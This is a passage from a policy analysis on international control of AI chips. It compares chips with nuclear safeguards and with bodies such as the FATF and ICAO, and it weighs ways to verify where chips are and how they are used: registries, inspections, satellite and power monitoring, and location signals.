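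Some of that equipment was for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium using large magnets. The United States had used them for its first bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so foreign governments were not looking for them. A secret AI project might similarly use gaming cards, which would not appear in a register of data centre chips.

Iraq also tried to use material it had declared. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began preparing to make a bomb from the highly enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, even though inspectors checked that fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work.

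Baker attributes the agency's failures to a system designed around declared facilities. In 1993 the agency began working on ways to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that adopts the protocol must also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit nearly any location at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Each country chooses whether to adopt it, and about 140 have brought it into force. Iran had been applying it provisionally but stopped in 2021.

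Inspectors still need to know where to look. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed Iran's main secret enrichment facility, at Natanz, before IAEA inspectors went there. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) instead credits the IAEA's system with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment facilities. The IAEA depends on governments to volunteer intelligence, and a chip agency would too.

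Declarations can still help catch a country that lies. The agency concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor, and one clue was a large purchase of barite, a mineral that can shield against radiation. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but according to the shipping papers it was for filtering acid.

In 1992, the International Atomic Energy Agency's own measurements showed that North Korea's declaration about its plutonium was wrong. That was a success for nuclear accountancy, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

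### Chips and fissile material

The table compares AI chips with fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can be used in bombs.

| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the suppliers' list | One company for some steps |
| Detection | Radiation and microscopic particles | No radiation; large sites use a lot of power |
| Civilian use | Mainly electricity, research and medicine | Most industries |
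| Owners | Mostly governments and licensed operators | Mostly companies, of which five own 71% of AI compute |
| Loss of value | Very slow | A few years in service |
| Dangerous amount | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | No fixed amount |

Sastry and colleagues think the concentration of chip production may give controls on AI chips an advantage over nuclear safeguards. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold enriched uranium and plutonium, because smugglers already take chips into China and Chinese companies may eventually copy the technology.

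The smuggling argument is fairly weak, because nuclear controls were worth having even though the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network supplied enrichment equipment or designs to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Uranium ore is also fairly common, and the main barrier to a uranium bomb is enrichment, which requires difficult manufacturing, as chips do. The argument about Chinese production is much stronger, because a group of exporters that didn't include China would lose control of the supply once Chinese factories caught up.

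A bigger difference is that civilian and military uses are harder to tell apart for AI chips than for nuclear material. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and military activity, whereas an AI system that helps scientists design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. They overstate how clear the nuclear line is. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, and reprocessing used fuel, which France does for its power stations, can also supply plutonium for weapons. But an inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% has strong evidence that it could be used in a bomb, while an inspector can't tell by measuring a chip whether its owner is designing drugs or poisons.

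Strict chip controls would also do more economic harm than strict nuclear controls. Nuclear reactors supply less than 10% of the world's energy, as AI Frontiers points out, and a country can do without them, but one without AI chips would fall behind in many industries. Ansari reports that the Chemical Weapons Convention may offer a closer parallel, because it controls chemicals that ordinary industry also uses.

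A chip agency could recover from its mistakes more easily than the IAEA can, because chips lose value quickly. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years, so material that inspectors missed decades ago could still go into a bomb. Chips that inspectors miss today will break down or fall far behind newer models within several years. But a chip agency would have to watch the factories constantly, since most of the world's computing power would come from recently made chips.

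Copying a trained AI model has no close nuclear equivalent. Sastry and colleagues note that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because a country still needs the material. But a thief could copy a trained model without moving any chips, so inspectors would not detect the theft by counting chips, even if the training run had been fully declared.

### How many chips are a significant quantity?

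*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that governments treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. It argues that the amount of compute influences an AI system's abilities much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's explosive power. This is loosely true, but safeguards need a specific threshold, like the 8 kg used for plutonium.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cap the training of a new model at 10²⁴ operations, which 490 H100s could reach in a month. If inspectors visited monthly, a significant quantity would therefore be 490 H100s. If they visited every three months, it would be about 160, because the owner would have three times as long to use the chips.

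The comparison between chips and nuclear material has a serious weakness, because a few chips can do the work of many if they run for longer. Sixteen H100s running for two and a half years can do as much work as 490 running for a month, whereas a hundred grams of plutonium cannot make a bomb however long the owner waits. Making a bomb also uses up the plutonium, while the 490 chips could train another model the next month. Sastry and colleagues therefore compare a chip with a centrifuge and a data centre with an enrichment plant. Those comparisons fit better than one between chips and uranium, and they suggest that inspectors should consider how long chips have been running as well as how many there are.

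The figure would also keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas the amount of plutonium that a bomb needs does not shrink in this way.

AI Frontiers adds that even one crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI depends on how good it is. Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on preventing the first bomb, but a chip agency would have to set a threshold on a continuous scale, and governments would disagree about where to set it. The article concedes that superintelligence might create a sharp divide between countries that have it and those without it, but calls the idea unproven.

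### Could the inspections work anyway?

Baker makes the best case for learning from nuclear inspections. He looked at agreements to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, limit American and Russian arsenals, and ban nuclear tests. Weak early verification systems failed several times, but the strongest widely used system for each type of agreement, such as comprehensive safeguards with the Additional Protocol, had no known major failure when he wrote in 2023.

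Baker concludes that checks on large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as nuclear inspections. Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so companies and governments might agree to disclose where their data centres are. He roughly estimates that direct inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. All this depends on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets.

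The record of detecting cheating is encouraging, but it includes only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and some successful cheating may still be secret. Detection also doesn't guarantee compliance. The United States accused Russia of developing a missile that their 1987 treaty banned, Russia denied it, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, but that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.

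The argument is right about how chips are used, since counting them would not reveal the phishing campaign. Counting could still be useful, because it could reveal that a country was moving thousands of chips to a secret site. IAEA safeguards are valuable for a similar reason. They do not cap how much reactor fuel a country may have, but they can reveal a diversion to weapons.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather have the United States and its allies deny China chips, cloud computing and manufacturing equipment. But they also want to control chips "already in the wild", which would require locating them. Smuggling, which they cite as an argument against a treaty, is just as much a problem for their own plan.

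Their warning about the rewards for joining is better founded. Atoms for Peace spread technology and training that sometimes ended up in weapons programmes, and a treaty that promised chips to its members could have a similar effect, at least until the chips wore out.

Lee (2026), a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, is more hopeful, because the United States and the Soviet Union supported the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty while they were bitter rivals. But AI has not yet caused a shock comparable to those the two countries had experienced. They had seen what a bomb did to Hiroshima, and Baker reports that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 pushed them towards the agreements that followed.

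Nuclear controls also took a long time to develop. The IAEA began work twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Additional Protocol came forty years after that. If the computation needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about 530,000 times lower after twelve years. Baker recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as governments did with nuclear inspections. For chips, the founding agreement would have to give inspectors the legal authority to expand inspections quickly, because negotiating a new treaty after each failure would take too long.

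## Could an AI body work like those that supervise finance and aviation?

An AI body modelled on the ones for finance and aviation could push governments to regulate AI better, but it would have little direct say over who gets chips. Such bodies set standards and judge whether governments enforce them, but they do not inspect companies. They leave punishment to other countries, which may restrict flights or financial dealings with countries that do badly. An AI version would therefore not need foreign inspectors in American or Chinese data centres, but it would need the countries that supply chips to refuse sales to those that fail.

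### How the Financial Action Task Force judges countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) works against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no treaty. The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, created it in July 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. In April 1990 it issued forty recommendations to governments, such as making banks identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards, according to Trager (2026) in *Foreign Affairs*.

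Governments assess one another through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries rate a country's laws against each recommendation. The experts then visit for about two weeks, question officials and banks, and rate the country on eleven outcomes, such as whether prosecutors actually win convictions for money laundering.

A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the grey list, and the country must then carry out an agreed plan and report on its progress. The black list is for the worst cases, and in October 2025 it contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks all countries to make their banks examine business with blacklisted countries more closely, and it can call for harsher measures, such as limits on financial dealings.

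Banks often go further than the FATF asks. Leaving a small listed country is often cheaper for them than checking every customer there, and a bank that mishandles a risky customer can face large fines and lose the relationships it needs to make payments in dollars. HSBC, for example, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012, partly for handling Mexican drug money.

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Matthew Collin and colleagues studied records from the SWIFT payment network in 2016 and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. It is hard to attribute either drop to the listing itself, because listed countries often have other problems that might have put off investors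 anyway.

Being listed also seems to lead countries to change their laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF wanted.

### Bank capital and air safety

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no list of this kind. Central bank governors from a group of rich countries set it up at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks unpaid. In 1988 the committee agreed that an international bank should have capital, mainly shareholders' money, equal to at least 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. A bank needed $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to a company, but only $4 million for the same amount in mortgages, which counted at half their value.

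More than 100 countries adopted the 8% rule, although the committee has no legal power over them. It now publishes grades for its members' laws, but a bad grade carries no penalty. In 2014 it judged the European Union's capital rules "materially non-compliant", and European banks kept trading with the rest of the world. Banks also got around the 8% rule by moving loans into separate companies, much as Nvidia designed chips just below American limits.

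Aviation has more effective penalties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, audits how well governments supervise their airlines and publishes the results. National regulators then decide which foreign airlines to admit. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if it finds that their government does not meet ICAO standards. After the FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but could not open new ones for more than two years.

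Accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding treaty, to 23 in 2019, although air travel grew enormously. Some of this decline came from better aircraft and radar rather than from ICAO.

ICAO has never had power over the supply of air travel. When 52 governments met in Chicago in late 1944, Britain, one of ICAO's founders, proposed an international authority that would allocate routes and regulate fares. The United States, which led the world in aircraft production, wanted open competition. The governments agreed much more easily on weather reports and pilots' licences than on this question, which they never really settled. Since then, countries have mostly traded landing rights in bilateral deals.

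Regroup Playbook recommends the same division for AI, with a global body for safety rules and smaller agreements on export controls and access to compute. An "ICAO for AI" of this kind would therefore have no authority over chips.

### Certifying countries

Trager wants to use the trade in chips to enforce the safety rules. The idea comes from the 2023 paper he wrote with eleven co-authors, two of them from Microsoft. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. The organization would not cover AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes.

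To earn a certificate, a country would have to require licences for frontier models (those trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP), for companies that do a lot of training, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. Licensed data centres would have to account for every AI chip they bought from manufacturers, refuse unlicensed developers, and report customers who trained frontier models.

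In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a country should be certified only if it bans imports of products that involve AI from uncertified countries. It might also have to stop exporting AI chips to them. International agreements are often hard to enforce because punishing a country that breaks one usually takes special effort, and each government would rather leave the job to someone else. Under this rule, a government that didn't impose the required bans would lose its own certificate.

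Trager and colleagues cite Steven Hoffman and others' 2022 review of treaties as evidence that trade penalties work. But the treaties that the review found successful were mostly about trade and finance, so they are weak evidence that trade penalties would make a safety agreement work.

Trager's 2026 article keeps most of this plan and adds detail about hardware. Members could refuse to export Dutch lithography machines, German optical equipment, South Korean memory, and Japanese and Taiwanese chipmaking materials to countries on the organisation's list. The safety standards could ban models that pose serious biological risks, require outside testing, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision.

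In IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, a former G20 negotiator says he thinks governments could set up an international AI organisation within months, because a declaration by leaders or ministers would be enough. He also cites the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as proof that governments can move quickly. However, the FATF did not publish its first blacklist until June 2000, eleven years after its founding. An AI organisation that took as long to start penalising countries would be of little use.

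Another advantage of doing without a treaty is that Taiwan, whose government regulates TSMC, could take part. Taiwan has no seat at ICAO, but it belongs to the FATF's regional partner for Asia and the Pacific under the name Chinese Taipei, and it could join an AI body in the same way.

### How one chip sale would proceed

An Indonesian company that wanted 2,000 H100s for a new data centre would need an Indonesian licence, because the data centre would have more than 1,000 chips. Assessors would already have examined Indonesia's AI law and its regulator, and the organisation would have certified the country.

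The seller would then apply to the American licensing office, which would check Indonesia's certification status. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be required but not to guarantee a license, so the office could still refuse, perhaps because it suspected the chips would end up in China. If it approved the sale, the company would add the chips to the records it gave the Indonesian regulator. No international official would have approved the order or seen the chips.

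At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, a customer who later rented all 2,000 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks using 16-bit numbers, or about one week using 8-bit numbers. The data centre would have to check the customer's licence before training began and report the run to the regulator.

If assessors later found that the regulator ignored such reports, they could have Indonesia put on a grey list, and Indonesian companies would probably face more questions about each order. If Indonesia were then blacklisted, the United States would refuse to license new chips, but the 2,000 already in the building would keep running. A South Korean ban on high-bandwidth memory would make almost no difference, because Indonesian companies do not build AI chips and the memory goes to packaging plants in places such as Taiwan. A ban on ordinary RAM would do real damage, but mainly to people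 who make or buy phones and PCs.

That kind of damage could also be a legal problem. World trade rules allow restrictions that are necessary to protect human life, and Trager and colleagues think well-designed controls would qualify. A trade panel would ask how much a ban contributed to safety and whether a milder measure would be enough. An agreed international standard would help a government defend a ban on AI chips, but the government would struggle to defend a ban on memory for phones.

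The scheme has no limit on how many chips a certified country may buy and no rule for sharing them out in a shortage. The organisation could keep a register of hardware, which Trager and colleagues recommend exploring. Apart from that, its power would be to influence national governments' licensing decisions.

### Could chip suppliers do what banks do?

Shlomit Wagman, who spent years designing and evaluating FATF standards, argues in Fortune (2026) that finance is a useful model for AI because both industries are run by private companies operating across many countries. She admits the financial system is far from perfect, but says it changed behaviour without waiting decades for countries to ratify treaties.

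The comparison is weaker for the sale of chips. Customers need their bank every day, so banks can hurt a listed country immediately by cutting off service. Nvidia cannot take back a chip it has sold, so a country that expected to be blacklisted could stock up first, as Chinese companies did with 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American controls took effect.

On the other hand, there are thousands of banks and only three large makers of high-bandwidth memory, so governments would have far fewer companies to supervise. These companies would lose little by turning away a customer now, because they have already sold much of their output years ahead. After the shortage, they would have more reason to look for exceptions. Governments would then need penalties larger than the profit from a forbidden sale, like those that made banks so cautious.

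Companies that rent out computing power are much more like banks. They provide a continuing service, can see roughly how much each customer uses, and can cut a customer off at once. Trager proposes that they report suspicious activity, as banks do. Their cooperation would matter a good deal in China's case. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology companies rent a fifth of their AI computing power remotely, and says the share could reach a third next year as new data centres open.

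But some of the largest owners of chips also develop AI models. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. A national regulator would have to check such companies directly.

### When a major country stays outside

The FATF's record with powerful countries is mixed. It blacklisted Russia in 2000, and Russia reformed its laws, left the list in 2002 and joined the FATF the next year. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023. Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia again, but the FATF decides by consensus, and China and India have reportedly been among the members opposed. No G7 country has been on its black or grey list.

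An AI organisation would also struggle to put pressure on China, because the United States already refuses to sell China the best chips and so cannot threaten to stop. China still has things to lose, including access to older lithography machines and rented computing power. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that Chinese analysts privately admit the country's AI companies would suffer greatly without American chips, including those in data centres elsewhere in Asia. But China can retaliate. In 2025 it threatened to cut off supplies of rare earths, and President Trump lowered tariffs.

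Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that the United States must be prepared to threaten such restrictions to get an agreement, and that China will not accept one that leaves it permanently in second place. Certification could in principle meet China's objection, since a certified China would qualify for the same chips as anyone else. But if a certificate is only a necessary condition, Washington could still refuse to approve exports. To prevent this, exporting countries would have to give certified countries a presumption of approval, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

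If the United States stayed outside, the organisation could hardly penalise countries by withholding chips. The other members could not stop American companies from selling chips to a blacklisted country, and South Korea would be very reluctant to stop selling memory to its best customers. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a key market could lead other countries to drop their trade bans as well. In a recent example from taxation, governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but according to IPS Journal the effort unravelled when Trump withdrew the United States in 2025.

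Trager still thinks the organisation would be worth founding without the United States or China, because American and Chinese companies want to sell AI in Europe, India and Japan. That is plausible, but the organisation's leverage would then come from access to customers rather than from chips, as he wants.

### Poor countries and compliance on paper

Critics complain that the FATF mostly lists poor countries, while a great deal of dirty money passes through rich ones. After the October 2024 update, 14 of the 24 countries on the grey list were African. The FATF changed its criteria that month to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial systems. The least developed countries now normally get two years to improve instead of one, and the FATF usually puts them under review only if they pose a significant risk.

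A threshold of 1,000 chips would spare many poor countries, because they have no data centres that large. In poor countries that do have them, Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies for the government if it asked. They cite help that ICAO arranged for Kyrgyzstan after a poor audit in 2016, when experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there.

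The import ban is more worrying. Trager and colleagues would ban imports of any product developed with AI from an uncertified country. If China were uncertified, a Bangladeshi clothing company that used a free Chinese model to design shirts could lose its European customers. Customs officers could not tell from a shirt which model the designer had used, so they would have to rely on paperwork, which large companies can produce more easily than small ones. A ban limited to AI products and services would avoid most of these problems.

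Critics also say that countries learn to satisfy the assessors without doing much about money laundering. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and colleagues cite this as a success, though they accept that trends in money laundering are hard to measure. The FATF report behind those figures also found that nearly all the countries it had assessed were still poor at getting banks and other companies to prevent money laundering.

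The United States is an example of the problem. In 2016 the FATF rated it non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. Congress then passed a law requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the rating in March 2024. A year later the Treasury exempted American companies from the law.

Anyone can read a country's laws to see whether it has adopted the standards, which Trager considers an advantage, but the laws would not show whether a regulator enforced them. To judge enforcement, an AI organisation would need something like the FATF's eleven outcomes, and its assessors would need evidence from inside the regulator. Such evidence could be difficult to get in China, which Chatham House says cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training processes. Trager and colleagues leave such access to national regulators to keep technical secrets from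 spreading, so the assessors would depend heavily on what those regulators chose to show them.

With chips, the assessors could check at least one figure. They could compare the number that manufacturers reported shipping to a country with the number its regulator could account for. Money laundering has no equivalent figure, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder.

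## Could an international body check who holds chips and how they are used?

An international body could start registering new AI chips and inspecting declared data centres soon after governments agreed to give it access. It would find it much harder to detect data centres that a government wanted to hide, especially small ones. Inspectors could also check what chips were computing, but for the next few years they would have to see a lot of secret company and military information to do so, because most of the tools for checking without seeing it have not been built.

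Several researchers have listed and rated the possible methods. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms from currently deployable to speculative. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten checks that American officials, exporters or auditors could introduce in about a year. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examine how rival states could check each other's largest AI projects, those that use thousands of chips for months. The table draws on their ratings.

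| Method | What an inspector learns | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips | Customers and order sizes | Needs some engineering |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a building | Layout and capacity of the site | Ready |
| Satellite images and power records | Where large sites are | Little beyond a site's size | Ready for large sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Possibly a great deal | Ready, but results uncertain |
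| Location signals | Roughly where a chip is | Very little | About a year |
| Repeating samples of training | Whether a training record is true | Code, data and models | Needs research |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips did the declared work | Code, data and models, if the devices are insecure | Needs research |
| Guarantees built into chips | Chosen facts about a computation | Very little, if they work | Years away |

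### Counting new chips

A registry would give every AI chip an identity and record each owner from the factory to the scrapyard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that tracking each chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and installation would be enough to keep new chips under control. So few plants can make AI chips that inspectors could watch all of them, and governments could halt production at any plant inspectors could not track. Inspectors could also check the number of chips recorded against sales of high-bandwidth memory.

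Factory inspectors would learn how many chips each customer had ordered and how many had failed testing, information that companies normally keep confidential. The body could limit the harm to companies by publishing only national totals.

Chips become harder to follow once they leave the factory. Some buyers get them directly from Nvidia, others from server makers or from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. Auditors could pick chips at random and follow each one through its licence, invoice, shipping papers and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low, because documents can be false and small resellers are spread over many countries. They would use it mainly to confirm that American companies were not selling directly to forbidden customers.

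American exporters already file the details of each shipment electronically. Only American agencies can read these filings, which show what a buyer has received over the years but not what it has now. One American programme requires operators of approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A treaty could extend that duty to every declared site and require owners to register each resale, as they do with cars.

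### Inspecting declared sites

Before a visit, the operator would send inspectors a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors would then choose some chips at random and check that they were present and working.

Inspectors could detect a substantial loss by checking a small random sample. If 100 of 10,000 declared chips were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors about a 95% chance of noticing. If only ten were missing, they would have to check about 2,600 for the same chance. Random checks would therefore suit large data centres, while a small site would need a full count.

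Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive and expensive, and would use them only for risky exports. Inspectors also have to be hard to fool. American prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro staged an inspection of equipment that they had already sent to China.

Live video tours directed by an auditor would be cheaper but easier to manipulate. A newer idea is to ask an owner, at short notice, to send back a few chips the auditor has chosen. Avellar and Grunewald expect this to work well, though no export control agency does it yet.

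The Bureau of Industry and Security could not do all this alone. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the whole agency in the 2027 financial year, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt even this would be enough. They suggest letting accredited private auditors do much of the work. An international body could use private auditors too, but it would have to stop companies from choosing lenient ones.

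Someone other than the seller should also count the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of its chips that Megaspeed had deployed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Yet Megaspeed had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites.

### Chips already sold

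A registry set up today would have a large gap in its ownership records. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. These figures match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research would still leave around a million unaccounted for.

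That is about 2,000 times the 490 H100s that could, within a month, reach the training ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The missing chips probably have many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, but inspectors could not assume so. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. The data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

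Export licences can supply some of the missing information. The Trump administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The licences name the approved buyers but do not show how many chips arrived or where they are now.

Governments would therefore have to declare their existing chips when they joined an agreement. Comparing these declarations with manufacturers' sales records, and allowing for chips that had broken or gone to non-members, could show that some chips were missing, but not who had them.

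The problem would shrink as old chips wore out. If the world's stock doubled every year, today's chips would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. But under a fixed ceiling, the surviving chips would still matter, because an old H100 does as many operations per second as a new one.

### Finding undeclared sites

If the registry captured every new chip, a hidden data centre could only use old ones, but somebody would still have to find it.

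Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of 2,000 square metres. A row of big cooling towers would look odd beside a building that small, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It recognised every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones.

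Like Scher and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site can be detected fairly reliably only if it has at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They admit that this figure is based on one study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the figure applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government were hiding it, they think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents might go unnoticed.

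Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on the agreement's ceiling for training runs. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, with 8-bit numbers, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations, the ceiling Scher and colleagues propose, in about a day and a half. They would need four years to reach 10²⁷, the ceiling in two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Satellites could therefore do much of the monitoring for an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs, but an agreement as strict as Scher and colleagues' would need other methods.

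Electricity records could help, because a data centre uses a lot of power day and night. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have counted 137 such mines. Ansari points out that nobody has published the rate of false alarms from looking for AI training in power data. Inspectors would also need the local electricity company to cooperate, whereas satellite images can be taken without anyone's permission. A 2023 study estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s.

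People are another source of information. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews fairly simple to set up, but are unsure how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a secret and how loyal they are. These methods too are more useful for finding large sites than small ones, because a large project needs many engineers, electricians and suppliers, while a small one may need very few.

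The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10–30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Officials would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and the bill would protect employees from dismissal. An engineer who reported a secret government project to an international body would need more protection, perhaps including asylum abroad.

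*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends focusing verification on chips rather than on the buildings that house them. Developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, which makes each building harder to spot, but all the chips still come from the same few factories.

### Location signals

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China.

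A slow answer proves much less than a fast one, because ordinary networks add delays. The method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The H100 already has security features that could sign the answers.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, and as not invasive because it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing or its exact address. They would run it constantly as a first check and send inspectors when something looked wrong. But it can't locate a chip that is switched off in a warehouse, and it works only if the chip's key stays secret.

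Since December 2025, Nvidia has offered Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips. It estimates the chips' location partly from network delays. Tom's Hardware reported that using it was mostly voluntary at first and that Nvidia did not automatically receive the location data.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia says the software covers over 100,000 data centre chips. Even if they were all B300s, each equivalent to about 3.4 H100s, 100,000 of them would be less than 2% of the world's stock.

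### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached forbidden users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

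A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). It is not yet law, but in early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to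 require Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account, at least for customers who cooperate.

The Act might not require any change to the chips themselves. Instead of location signals, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would have accepted regular on-site audits or, in some cases, certificates from an American company that controlled the chips. These alternatives would make compliance easier for companies, but certificates would be less useful to a foreign government that did not trust American companies.

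An international body would also find large gaps in the resulting records. The duty applies before a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, so it would not cover chips that stay where they are. It would not cover chips in American data centres either, although the United States has more AI chips than any other country and China would presumably want to know about them first.

### Checking what chips are doing

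Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal how it is being used. Cloud companies' billing records provide some evidence, since they list how many chips each customer used, what type they were and for how long. Ansari rates this method as deployable now. It doesn't require anyone to read the customer's code or data. However, it misses companies that use their own chips, and one cloud company's records don't show what a customer rented from another.

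Software can also classify computing jobs as AI training or other work from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time. If it were equally accurate for both kinds of work, and 10 of 1,000 jobs were training, it would flag nine or ten of those but also wrongly flag about 50 of the other 990. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when the customer tries to disguise the training.

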